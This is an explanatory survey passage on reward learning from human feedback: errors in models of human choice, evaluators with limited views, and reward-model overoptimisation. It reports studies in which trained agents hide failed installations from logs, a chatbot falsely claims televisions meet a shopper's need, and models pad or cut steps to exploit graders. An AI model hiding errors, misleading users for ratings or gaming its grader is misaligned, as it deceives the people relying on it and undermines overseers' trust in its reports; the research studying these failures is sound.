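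### When small errors stay small

The second theorem requires people's choices to respond smoothly to the reward, a condition called strong log-concavity. When $\theta$ is a single number, this means that for some constant $c > 0$, every action, situation and value of $\theta$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial \theta^2} \log \pi(a \mid s;\theta) \le -c$$

If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against $\theta$, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, and $c$ is the least it may bend. Hong and colleagues impose this on both the real person and the assumed model, and prove that

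$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, d^{\text{w}}$$

The reason is easiest to see with plenty of data. At the true reward, the observer's average loss exceeds the lowest loss any model could reach by exactly the average model error, so moving to $\tilde\theta$ cannot reduce the loss by more than that. Because of the curvature, the loss at a distance $\Delta$ from its minimum is at least $c\Delta^2/2$ higher than at the minimum. So $c\Delta^2/2$ cannot exceed the average model error, which gives the bound. This version of the argument needs the condition to hold only for the assumed model, so a developer can check it.

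The bound applies to the squared reward error, so halving the guaranteed limit on the reward error requires reducing the model error to a quarter. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar square-root rate for learning from comparisons when the learner must estimate a hidden part of the situation.

For the Bradley-Terry formula, the curvature $c$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the more popular choice. It falls from 0.25 for an even split to about 0.01 when 99% of people agree, so the multiplier $2/c$ rises from 8 to about 200. Small errors in the human model therefore matter most when choices are nearly unanimous. The inferred value gap is 4.6 at 99% agreement and 6.9 at 99.9%, so a slip rate below 1% can change the inferred gap by half.

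The condition fails when an action becomes less attractive as $\theta$ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example in a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move if $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. If the person goes up, $\theta$ could be low or high, and a slight error in the human model can move the estimate from one range to the other.

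### One calibration for two domains

A model can rank every pair of options correctly and still distort the reward. Suppose an assistant works in two domains, and in each the better answer is worth 1 point more to people than the worse one. People choose more consistently in the second domain, perhaps because its answers are easier to compare, so $\beta$ is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. They pick the better answer 73% of the time in the first and 88% in the second.

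A developer who calibrates the model on the first domain sets $\beta$ to 1 everywhere. The model then converts 73% to a gap of 1 and 88% to a gap of 2. Both rankings are right, but the learned reward gives the second domain twice the weight it should have. If a change to the assistant loses the whole gap in the first domain and gains 80% of the gap in the second, people are worse off by 0.2 points, while the learned reward rises by 0.6.

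This is consistent with the theorem. In the second domain, the model error is 0.067, as calculated earlier, and the assumed model's curvature between gaps of 1 and 2 is at least 0.105, so the squared reward error can be at most 1.28, and it is actually 1. Calibrating on the second domain instead gives gaps of 0.5 and 1, which have the same unequal ratio.

More comparisons would not help, because they would only measure the 73% and the 88% more exactly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on how well a fitted model predicts behaviour, in which some terms shrink as observations accumulate but the term for misspecification does not.

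It helps to measure consistency separately in each domain. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied the same problem across types of feedback, since a person may find it much easier to compare two robot movements than to demonstrate one. The researchers gave each simulated person four known goals, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and fitted the consistency parameter $\beta$. They then inferred an unknown goal from five more pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted value led to much better rewards than the usual default of 1, and did about as well as the true $\beta$. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes other work that used tasks with known rewards to estimate people's beliefs about how their surroundings work.

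Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who cannot measure $\beta$ to guess low. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option worth 1 point less than the alternative. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ gives that choice a 27% probability under the true reward, while one who assumes $\beta = 5$ gives it 0.7% and so nearly rules out the true reward after one mistake. But a low guess protects only against overconfidence. In the two-domain example, the developer's $\beta$ is too low for the second domain, which inflates that domain's weight.

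### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward errors stay small under more natural biases. Their simulated person moved through three grids of eight by four squares, containing a goal worth 3 points, a waypoint worth 1 and patches of lava worth nothing. The person's moves went astray 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the goal's value and compared 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. The researchers made the person underestimate the chance of going astray or give later rewards too little weight. The observer assumed the person was a noisy planner with neither bias.

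In all three grids, the reward error grew with the average model error, but less than proportionally. In one grid, the reward error rose fastest as the mistake about stray moves grew, but so did the model error. The divergence between the policies therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

These results are much more encouraging than the guarantees that Hong and colleagues derive for the same two biases. For false beliefs about what actions lead to, they prove that

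$$d^{\text{w}} \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\Delta_P$ the largest total error in the believed probabilities. The grids have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. For a person who thinks that moves go astray 29% of the time instead of 30%, $\Delta_P$ is 0.02 and the limit is 1,500. No divergence in such a grid can exceed about 150, so the formula guarantees nothing here. The evidence that small biases do little harm comes from the experiments.

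The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer used 10,000 observations of the flight to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad was in. The researchers repeated this with ten datasets. One simulated pilot misjudged the power of the engines, and another had not finished learning to fly. The error in the learned reward again rose less than proportionally to the error in the human model.

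Finally, ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a network to imitate their pooled flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The observer's model mixed a near-optimal pilot with the imitation network. The more often it followed the imitation network, the smaller the model error and the reward error became.

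A mixture of this kind moves straight towards the right answer, but real improvements to a human model may not. If two of a person's biases partly cancel out, a model that includes only one can infer a worse reward than a model that includes neither. The theorem's upper limit on the reward error falls as the model improves, but the error itself can still rise. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, while a person's real preferences involve many.

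### Which wrong models still give the right reward

Skalse and Abate (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by allowing the observer to consider every possible reward. They asked which errors in the choice model leave the learned reward with exactly the same best policies as the true reward, and which preserve the true reward's ranking of all policies. They compared three standard models: perfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, and maximum causal entropy, which assumes that people trade reward against keeping their actions varied.

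| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choices | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on variety only |

The Boltzmann model does well on the best policies because a person's suboptimal choices can follow almost any pattern. It fails with the short-sighted walker of the previous section, whose most frequent action is not the best one. A wrong $\beta$ does not change the ranking because it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant. But the theorem allows only one $\beta$ for the entire task, so it does not cover a person who is more consistent in some situations than in others, as in the two-domain example.

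*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced these exact criteria with a distance, and criticised the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use. In the two-domain example, the true gaps are 1 and 1. Learned gaps of 2 and 2 do no harm but have a squared error of 2, while gaps of 1 and 2 lead to bad trade-offs but have a squared error of only 1. Skalse and Abate first remove any difference between two rewards that cannot affect how they rank policies. They then scale both rewards to the same size and halve the distance between them, which gives a number from 0 to 1. Scaling and comparing the gaps in this way gives an error of 0 for the harmless pair and 0.16 for the harmful one.

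By this measure, no continuous choice model, including Boltzmann rationality, is safe against small errors in the observed behaviour. A person who values one option 0.02 points more than another picks it 50.5% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.5% of the time. Their behaviour is almost the same, but the two rewards are as far apart as possible after scaling. Under Hong and colleagues' measure, the difference between the rewards would be negligible. That is reasonable if the person is nearly indifferent, since the wrong option is almost as good for them. If the person cares a great deal but chooses erratically, the mistake can be serious even though the percentages are the same.

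Skalse and Abate also show that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can lead to a reward almost unrelated to the true one. Their argument changes the reward without changing behaviour. They assign a number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation $s$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The person loses on leaving a situation whatever they gained on entering it, so their choices stay the same, and the observer cannot tell whether the learned reward should include the addition.

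Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the true one is 0.99. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 for one situation, entering it adds 980 and leaving it one step later subtracts 1,000, which is worth 990 at the moment of entry at the true discount factor. The learned reward therefore contains a penalty of 10 for going there, and the data provide no evidence against it. Since $\Phi$ can be as large as we like, so can the penalty. A small error in the assumed effects of actions causes a similar problem.

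Hong and colleagues also varied the discount factor and found that errors grew only gradually. Their observer knew the form of the reward and had to estimate only one number, so its estimate could not include such a penalty. When the observer considers every possible reward, some changes to the reward have no effect on behaviour. The curvature in those directions is zero, so no positive $c$ exists and the reassuring theorem does not apply. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards the observer considers may avoid the worst cases, provided the set still contains the true reward.

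### Identifying a reward and using it elsewhere

The data generally do not single out one reward, even when interpreted with the correct human model. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside by assuming that the data do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which rewards remain indistinguishable under each of the three standard models, even when the model is right. They note that this ambiguity matters less for a developer who only wants to copy a person's behaviour than for one who wants to know what the person is trying to achieve.

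Watching the same person in different environments can remove much of the ambiguity, because a reward that fits the behaviour in one place may not fit it in another. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing the environments. It first cycles through all the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal the most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. After $n$ rounds, the largest loss in any environment shrinks roughly as $1/n$. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

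The guarantee assumes that the person chooses by a Boltzmann-like rule with a known $\beta$ and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the person departs from this rule, a further error remains, proportional to how far their behaviour falls short of optimal. This result is milder than Skalse and Abate's, partly because the known features limit which rewards the observer has to consider.

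Hong and colleagues' theorems concern the learned reward, not what happens when a system acts on it. Hong and colleagues explain that no limit on the reward error can also limit the later loss, because some environments greatly magnify small differences between the learned reward and what people value. Suppose people value two goods equally and the learned reward gives the second a weight of 1.1, a squared error of 0.01. If a system can give up 105 units of the first good for 100 of the second, the trade loses people 5 points but raises the learned reward by 5. Training favours such trades because they score well, which is one way that overoptimisation begins. Training can also lead the system into situations that people seldom visit. These situations count for almost nothing in the human model's average error, so the model can be wrong there even when that average is small.

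## Modelling what the evaluator sees and believes

People evaluating an AI system rate what they believe it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball and people judged it from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good feedback. They did want the ball grasped, so even an accurate model of their preferences would not have corrected the feedback unless it also included their mistaken belief about the hand.

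### How training comes to prefer a hidden error

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI agent does, such as a log of its commands. From an observation $o$, the evaluator forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which is the probability that the sequence of events $s$ lies behind it. If $G(s)$ is what the sequence is really worth to the evaluator, the observation appears to be worth

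$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

The evaluator then uses these apparent values to compare observations by the Boltzmann rule. Standard RLHF leaves out the evaluator's belief and treats each choice as a comparison of the events themselves. So even with unlimited data, it learns how good the events look to the evaluator, and training makes the agent's work look as good as possible.

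In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The log normally reports whether the CUDA installation succeeded, but the agent can add a command that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace. A log that mentions only the drivers could therefore mean either that the agent stopped there or that it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The table shows the values for an evaluator who thinks these two possibilities equally likely and who dislikes a hidden failure slightly more than an open one.

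| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows | Real value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |

The apparent value of −2 is the average of 1 and −5. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the normal installation is worth 3.5 points on average and looks worth 3.5. Hiding errors is worth 3 but looks worth 4.5, so training teaches the agent to hide them. The agent need not intend to deceive, because training reinforces whichever behaviour gets the better feedback.

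A more suspicious evaluator would remove this incentive to hide failures. If a hidden failure scores $r$ points lower than an open one, hiding looks better whenever the evaluator's probability of a hidden failure is below $5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$, as in the table, the evaluator must be at least 83% sure that a log showing only the drivers conceals a failure before the incentive disappears.

But suspicion can also make training worse. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point. An evaluator who sees the short log and is 90% sure that it hides a failure values the result at −4.4. A visible attempt to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Training therefore teaches the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the evaluator can see that nothing is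 hidden. When the chance of success is below one third, no level of suspicion leads standard training to the right behaviour.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, because the agent makes its work look better than it is, and the second overjustification, because the agent sacrifices too much to avoid looking bad. They prove that if the events fully determine the log, behaviour that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

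The limited view would not bias the ratings of an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves in general. Such an evaluator would know how often a short log hides a failure, so their ratings would on average equal the real value of the agent's behaviour. Real evaluators have to guess how often this happens, and the right guess changes as training changes the agent.

### What a model of the belief can recover

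A developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can look for values whose averages under those beliefs match the evaluator's choices. This works if only one set of values fits. Changing the value of each sequence by an amount $G'(s)$ leaves every choice the same if

$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

Lang and colleagues attach rewards to single states, such as "drivers installed", and add them up over a sequence. They use the term "ambiguity" for the changes that satisfy the equation and can arise from such rewards. If the only such change is zero, the choices determine the value of every sequence up to a constant, which is harmless because it raises all sequences equally.

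The ambiguity disappears in an example where the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, a package called NumPy. The normal NumPy installation logs only errors, so a log that doesn't mention NumPy can mean a silent success or no attempt. Standard training teaches the agent to skip NumPy if the evaluator is 90% sure that such a log means a silent success, and to produce long logs that the evaluator doesn't want if the evaluator is only 10% sure. But a developer who knows this belief can work out what the evaluator values. Each state involved in stopping after Python also occurs in sequences whose logs have only one explanation, so the developer can infer what stopping is worth from the other comparisons. If the evaluator is 90% sure of a silent success and values the ambiguous log 4.5 points above stopping, a success must be worth 5 points more than stopping.

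The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, the feedback shows only that a successful installation is worth 10 points on average. Both kinds of success could be worth 10 points, or a normal success could be worth 0 and a success with the hiding command 20. An algorithm that infers the second pair of values will train the agent to hide errors, even though its model of the evaluator is correct.

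Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator, using two settings of each. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four settings. In the fourth, a CUDA setting, the agent still hid errors. The researchers attributed their success in the other CUDA setting to luck, because ambiguity remained there too.

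These tests gave the algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs, which a developer would not have. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred values. The limit is loose when two very different sets of values would produce almost the same feedback.

### What a human belief model contains

Nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of events that might lie behind a long log. Lang and Forré think it more realistic that people judge an agent's work by its features, such as whether a program runs or contains a security flaw. Their human belief model has four parts:

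- the set of features the evaluator cares about;
- the real strength of each feature in every possible behaviour of the agent, written $\lambda$;
- the strength the evaluator believes each feature to have in each observation, written $\epsilon$;
- the weights on the features that the developer considers possible.

With $R_i$ as the weight of feature $i$, the real value of a behaviour $\xi$ and the evaluator's rating of an observation $o$ are

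$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, R_i \qquad\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, R_i$$

The weights are the same in both equations, so the developer can find them by fitting the second equation to the feedback and then use them in the first. The model also covers evaluators whose view is not limited, such as a person who sees a whole mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

The table simplifies one of their examples and adds ratings. The evaluator gives a working program 3 points, gives it 1 more if it is simple, and subtracts 5 if they notice a security flaw.

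| Program | Works | Simple | Has a flaw | Evaluator notices a flaw | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| B | Yes | No | No | No | 3 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | −2 |

Programs C and D have the same features, including a flaw, but the evaluator missed the flaw in C and rated it 3, while D was rated −2. A reward model based only on the programs' features has to give both the same score. Its best fit is 0.5, which shrinks the estimated penalty for the flaw from 5 points to 2.5. A model that also represents what the evaluator believed can attribute C's rating to the features the evaluator saw, and learn the full penalty from D.

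Without program D, the evaluator never notices a flaw, so the ratings give no information about how to weight flaws. A weight of +5 fits the ratings as well as −5, and the developer could end up rewarding insecure code. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if each behaviour has the same value under every set of weights that fits the feedback. One sufficient condition is that the real features of every behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator perceives in the observations. The evaluator can miss a kind of flaw some of the time, as long as they notice it in other cases and the developer knows which cases are which.

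Outside knowledge about how much an evaluator values each feature can replace some of the feedback. In an example with a child who rates stories, four ratings are enough to determine how much she likes each of four features. Three are enough if the developer already knows that children who enjoy scary stories dislike moral lessons just as strongly.

### Models that cover the evaluator

No developer can list an evaluator's features and blind spots exactly, so Lang and Forré require only that the developer's model cover the true model of the evaluator. It covers the true model if, for any weights the evaluator might have, some weights in the developer's model give every behaviour the same real value and every observation the same rating. The two models can use completely different features.

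A covering model that is also complete recovers the right values. At least one set of its weights gives both the ratings and the real values correctly, because the model covers the evaluator, and any other set that fits the ratings gives the same values, because the model is complete. The developer can therefore use any weights that fit the ratings, without knowing how the evaluator thinks.

The drawback of a covering model is that it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Any alternative values that fit the feedback under the true model also fit under the covering model, which may allow others as well.

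Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand that can press a button in a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below, so a scene and its upside-down mirror image look the same, and the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation. The developer's model lists all 16 arrangements of hand and button separately and assumes that only pressing can earn a reward. This model covers the evaluator whether or not it also requires rotated and mirrored scenes to have equal rewards, but it leaves no ambiguity only if it has that requirement. Without it, the model allows a reward that adds a point for pressing in one arrangement and subtracts a point for pressing in its upside-down mirror image. These changes cancel out in every rating, so the feedback can't rule this reward out.

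Choosing between narrow and general human models involves the same trade-off. A narrow belief model that describes one group of evaluators on one task can leave little ambiguity about their values. But if the developer gets a single blind spot wrong, the model may fail to cover those evaluators, and then the guarantee no longer applies. A more general model is more likely to cover them, and may still do so when the evaluators or tasks change, but it needs more varied feedback, or well-founded restrictions like the one on mirrored scenes, to identify one set of values.

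### When comparisons are enough

Lang and Forré's main results assume that evaluators give numerical ratings. Comparisons reveal those ratings only up to an unknown constant, which can distort the inferred values. All four programs in the table work, so comparing them shows that simplicity adds 1 point and a flaw subtracts 5, but not that working adds 3. That missing value matters once an agent writes a program that doesn't work.

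Comparisons recover the values up to a constant if the covering model is complete and balanced. In a balanced model, the feature strengths add up to the same total for every observation and to the same total for every behaviour, and the possible weights include equal weights on all features. Adding the same amount to every weight then raises all ratings equally and all real values equally, so the unknown constant in the ratings becomes a constant in the values. The earlier model of Lang and colleagues is balanced because probabilities add up to one and all sequences have the same length.

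Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a large neural network. The network's internal activity when it processes the agent's full behaviour would supply the real features, and its activity when it processes only what the evaluator saw would supply the believed ones. These features would not have to match the evaluator's, as long as a fixed linear formula could translate them into the evaluator's. Research that uses such formulas to extract recognisable concepts from networks gives the idea some support. However, a network's activity does not add up to a fixed total, so the guarantee for comparisons would not hold.

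It is harder to model an evaluator who sees everything but understands less than the network. For this case, Lang and Forré propose prompting the network to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Prompting may not be enough, because a network can give a wrong answer while its internal activity still reflects the right one. They call this part of their proposal the most speculative, and their paper contains no experiments.

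### Feedback before the consequences are known

Evaluators can also be wrong about what will happen after an interaction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a shopper who wants an 8K television when none of the three on offer has that resolution. A chatbot they trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of the televisions did. The shopper leaves satisfied, and the rating rewards the false claim before the shopper learns the truth.

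Their remedy, hindsight simulation, is to show evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. After the shopper decides what to buy, a separate model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television meets the requirement. This simulation does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising false hopes. The method tries to correct the evaluator's mistaken belief before it affects the feedback, whereas Lang and Forré model that belief.

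Liang and colleagues tested the method in shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. Each shopping task offered three products, and only the chatbot could see each one's price and eight other features. A large language model played the shopper and the evaluator, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. The researchers scored each outcome from the shopper's point of view. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero, whereas both rose during training with hindsight.

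They then recruited 200 people online to use two shopping chatbots, one trained on each kind of feedback. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy a product. They rated the chatbot immediately and again after the buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
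|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Liang and colleagues found that people's first ratings barely distinguished a chatbot that misled them from one that helped them. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with people's purchase scores. These results are direct evidence from real evaluators that immediate feedback can miss most of what matters to them.

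The study is weaker evidence about training, because a language model supplied all the training feedback and people judged only the finished chatbots. Participants also shopped for an assigned requirement instead of something they needed, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. But the benefits of training with hindsight extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the version trained with hindsight averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback.

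The simulated outcomes also have to be accurate. Checking a television against a list of features is easy, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences that unfold over many stages will need more elaborate simulation. A chatbot can't introduce errors into the simulation through persuasion, but training can still exploit errors the simulator already makes. For example, if the simulator regularly fails to predict that certain products will break after a year, a chatbot that recommends them will keep getting good feedback.

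## Reward models outside the domain they were trained on

A reward model also has errors that the assistant's training can exploit, and the usual test reveals few of them. Developers check the reward model's predictions against held-out comparisons, which are human choices excluded from its training. The outputs in those comparisons resemble the ones it was trained on. After enough training, however, the assistant writes answers unlike any that the raters compared, and the reward model may be less accurate on them.

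A reward model can end up outside its training domain in three ways. The assistant's outputs may change in style or content while users ask the same questions. Users may bring new tasks, such as medical questions when the raters judged only casual conversation. Or the assistant may serve new people, whose tastes and knowledge differ from the raters'. Training the assistant changes its outputs, so a reward model can fail even if its developers sampled the right tasks and people.

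### Why the highest scores deserve the least trust

Suppose the score of an output is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, quality with a variance of 1 and the error with a variance of $v$. The expected quality $q$ of an output with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{s}{1+v}$$

An output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2 if the reward model's error variance is 1, but only 0.4 if the variance is 9. The difference looks smaller in a test on random pairs of outputs, where the more accurate model ranks 75% correctly and the less accurate one 60%.

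A single reward model can have both kinds of error. Suppose the variance is 1 for familiar outputs, which make up 99% of what the assistant could write, and 9 for the unfamiliar 1%. Keeping only the outputs above a certain score is a crude substitute for training, and it gives these averages:

| Outputs kept | Unfamiliar share | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0 | 0 |
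| Score above 2 | 3% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Score above 4 | 31% | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Score above 6 | 96% | 7.2 | 0.8 |

The score rises throughout, while true quality peaks and then falls by half. Unfamiliar outputs are no better than familiar ones on average, but their scores vary more, so they account for most of the extreme scores. A test on random pairs would not reveal the problem, because unfamiliar outputs are so rare that accuracy would stay at about 75%.

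In this simple model, quality would slowly rise again at even higher thresholds, since an unreliable score still carries some information. But a real assistant can keep moving towards stranger outputs, where the errors may keep growing, and there is some evidence that they do. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a test with multiplications of large random numbers, which were unlikely to have been in the reward model's training data. The model's scores varied much more on these than on familiar material.

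### Overoptimisation and the usual defences

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, some language models trained against step-by-step graders of mathematics padded their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, while others wrote hardly any steps. Both habits exploited the grader without making the final answers more accurate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as training goes on. A "gold" reward model took the place of people and supplied the labels for a second reward model, the proxy. The researchers trained language models against the proxy and tracked the gold score. They measured how far each language model had moved by the KL divergence between its outputs and those of the model it started from. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

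$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4, and is back at its starting level when the divergence reaches 55. All the while, training continues to push the proxy score up.

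A developer can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write $n$ answers and keep the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-$n$, produces a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3 when $n = 54$. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-$n$, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Larger language models gained less from training against a given reward model, but overoptimised by about the same amount.

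Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those in the dataset. The same formula fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which these methods easily exaggerate, did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

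The standard defence is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from their summaries' scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score, so stopping training at the same divergence would have worked as well. The penalty limits how far an assistant moves from the starting model, whether the changes are good or bad. A clearer way of explaining a proof and a new way of flattering the user incur the same penalty if training has made them more probable by the same factor.

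Another defence is an ensemble, in which the developer combines the scores of several reward models so that a bad output scores well only if several of them overrate it. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that ensembles reduce overoptimisation without eliminating it. The earlier calculation suggests why. If four reward models each have an error variance of 9 and their errors are independent, averaging them cuts the variance to 2.25 and raises the expected quality of an output scoring 4 from 0.4 to 1.2. But if the models share an error with a variance of 6, and only the remaining 3 is independent, averaging four of them gives an expected quality of just 0.5, and averaging a thousand gives less than 0.6. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons are likely to share errors, because if the raters overlooked a kind of mistake, every model learns to overlook it too.

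New human labels for the assistant's current outputs address the cause more directly, since they make those outputs familiar to the reward model. If they reduced the error variance to 1 everywhere, outputs scoring above 6 would have an average quality of 3.2 instead of 0.8, although far fewer outputs would score that high. Further training soon changes the assistant's outputs again, so developers have to keep collecting labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises much of the earlier research for taking the reward model as given, without asking how far the outputs in its preference data had moved from the starting model. By that reasoning, the safe amount of training depends partly on which outputs people have judged.

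### How much accuracy reward models lose

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found that changing the responses lowered a reward model's accuracy more than changing the prompts did. On familiar material, the model chose the better response 72.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones.

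These losses in accuracy on pairs understate how much the expected quality of high-scoring outputs falls. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, and with every human label treated as correct, a fall from 72.3% to 65.7% means that the error variance rises from 1.4 to 3.5 and the expected quality of an output scoring 4 drops from 1.7 to 0.9. Reinforcement learning could reduce accuracy more than random words do, because it selects outputs that raise the score, whereas the random words were not chosen for their effect on it.

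LeVine and colleagues also took a method that detects unfamiliar inputs to classifiers and adapted it to flag prompts and responses outside the reward model's training domain. A developer could send the flagged responses to human raters instead of relying on the reward model's score.

How much accuracy a reward model loses on new tasks depends on how closely they resemble the tasks it was trained on. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, reward models trained to check mathematics work fairly well on physics and chemistry but much worse on psychology and history. Reward models trained on easier mathematics are also less accurate on competition problems. Even so, an imperfect reward model can still help a language model learn to solve harder problems. In one experiment in the survey, a language model trained against a reward model that had seen only easy problems solved 34.0% of the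 test problems, while one trained on worked solutions of every difficulty solved 31.4%.

Reward models have more difficulty with long answers that require specialist knowledge. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on pairs of long answers to encyclopaedic, scientific and medical questions. Four existing models chose the better answer between 49% and 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Further training on 27,000 comparisons of this kind raised one of them from 54% to 68%. The researchers' own model, which was trained on the same data and could also look up evidence with search tools, reached 91%.

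The success was partly specific to the domain. On two general benchmarks, the tool-using model averaged 78.5%, barely ahead of the 78.1% of a rival without tools that had trained on far more data. The labels also came from a rule instead of from people. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, one with a reference document and one without, and the rule labelled the first as better. Part of the 91% may therefore come from recognising which answers were written with a document.

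*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests models against human judgements of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each of its 3,725 comparisons comes with a written criterion, and a model must choose which output meets it better or call a tie. The best commercial model tested was right 66.5% of the time. Models did worst on generated audio, generated 3D objects and edited images, which are rare in preference data. The annotators were three doctoral students in computer science, so the benchmark reflects the judgements of a very narrow group of people.

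### New people and stated preferences

InstructGPT's reward model lost less than three percentage points of accuracy when predicting the preferences of labellers who had not contributed to its training, but those labellers were contractors on the same project, and users differ much more. A lawyer and a teenager may want different answers to the same question, and an average of all raters' preferences may suit neither.

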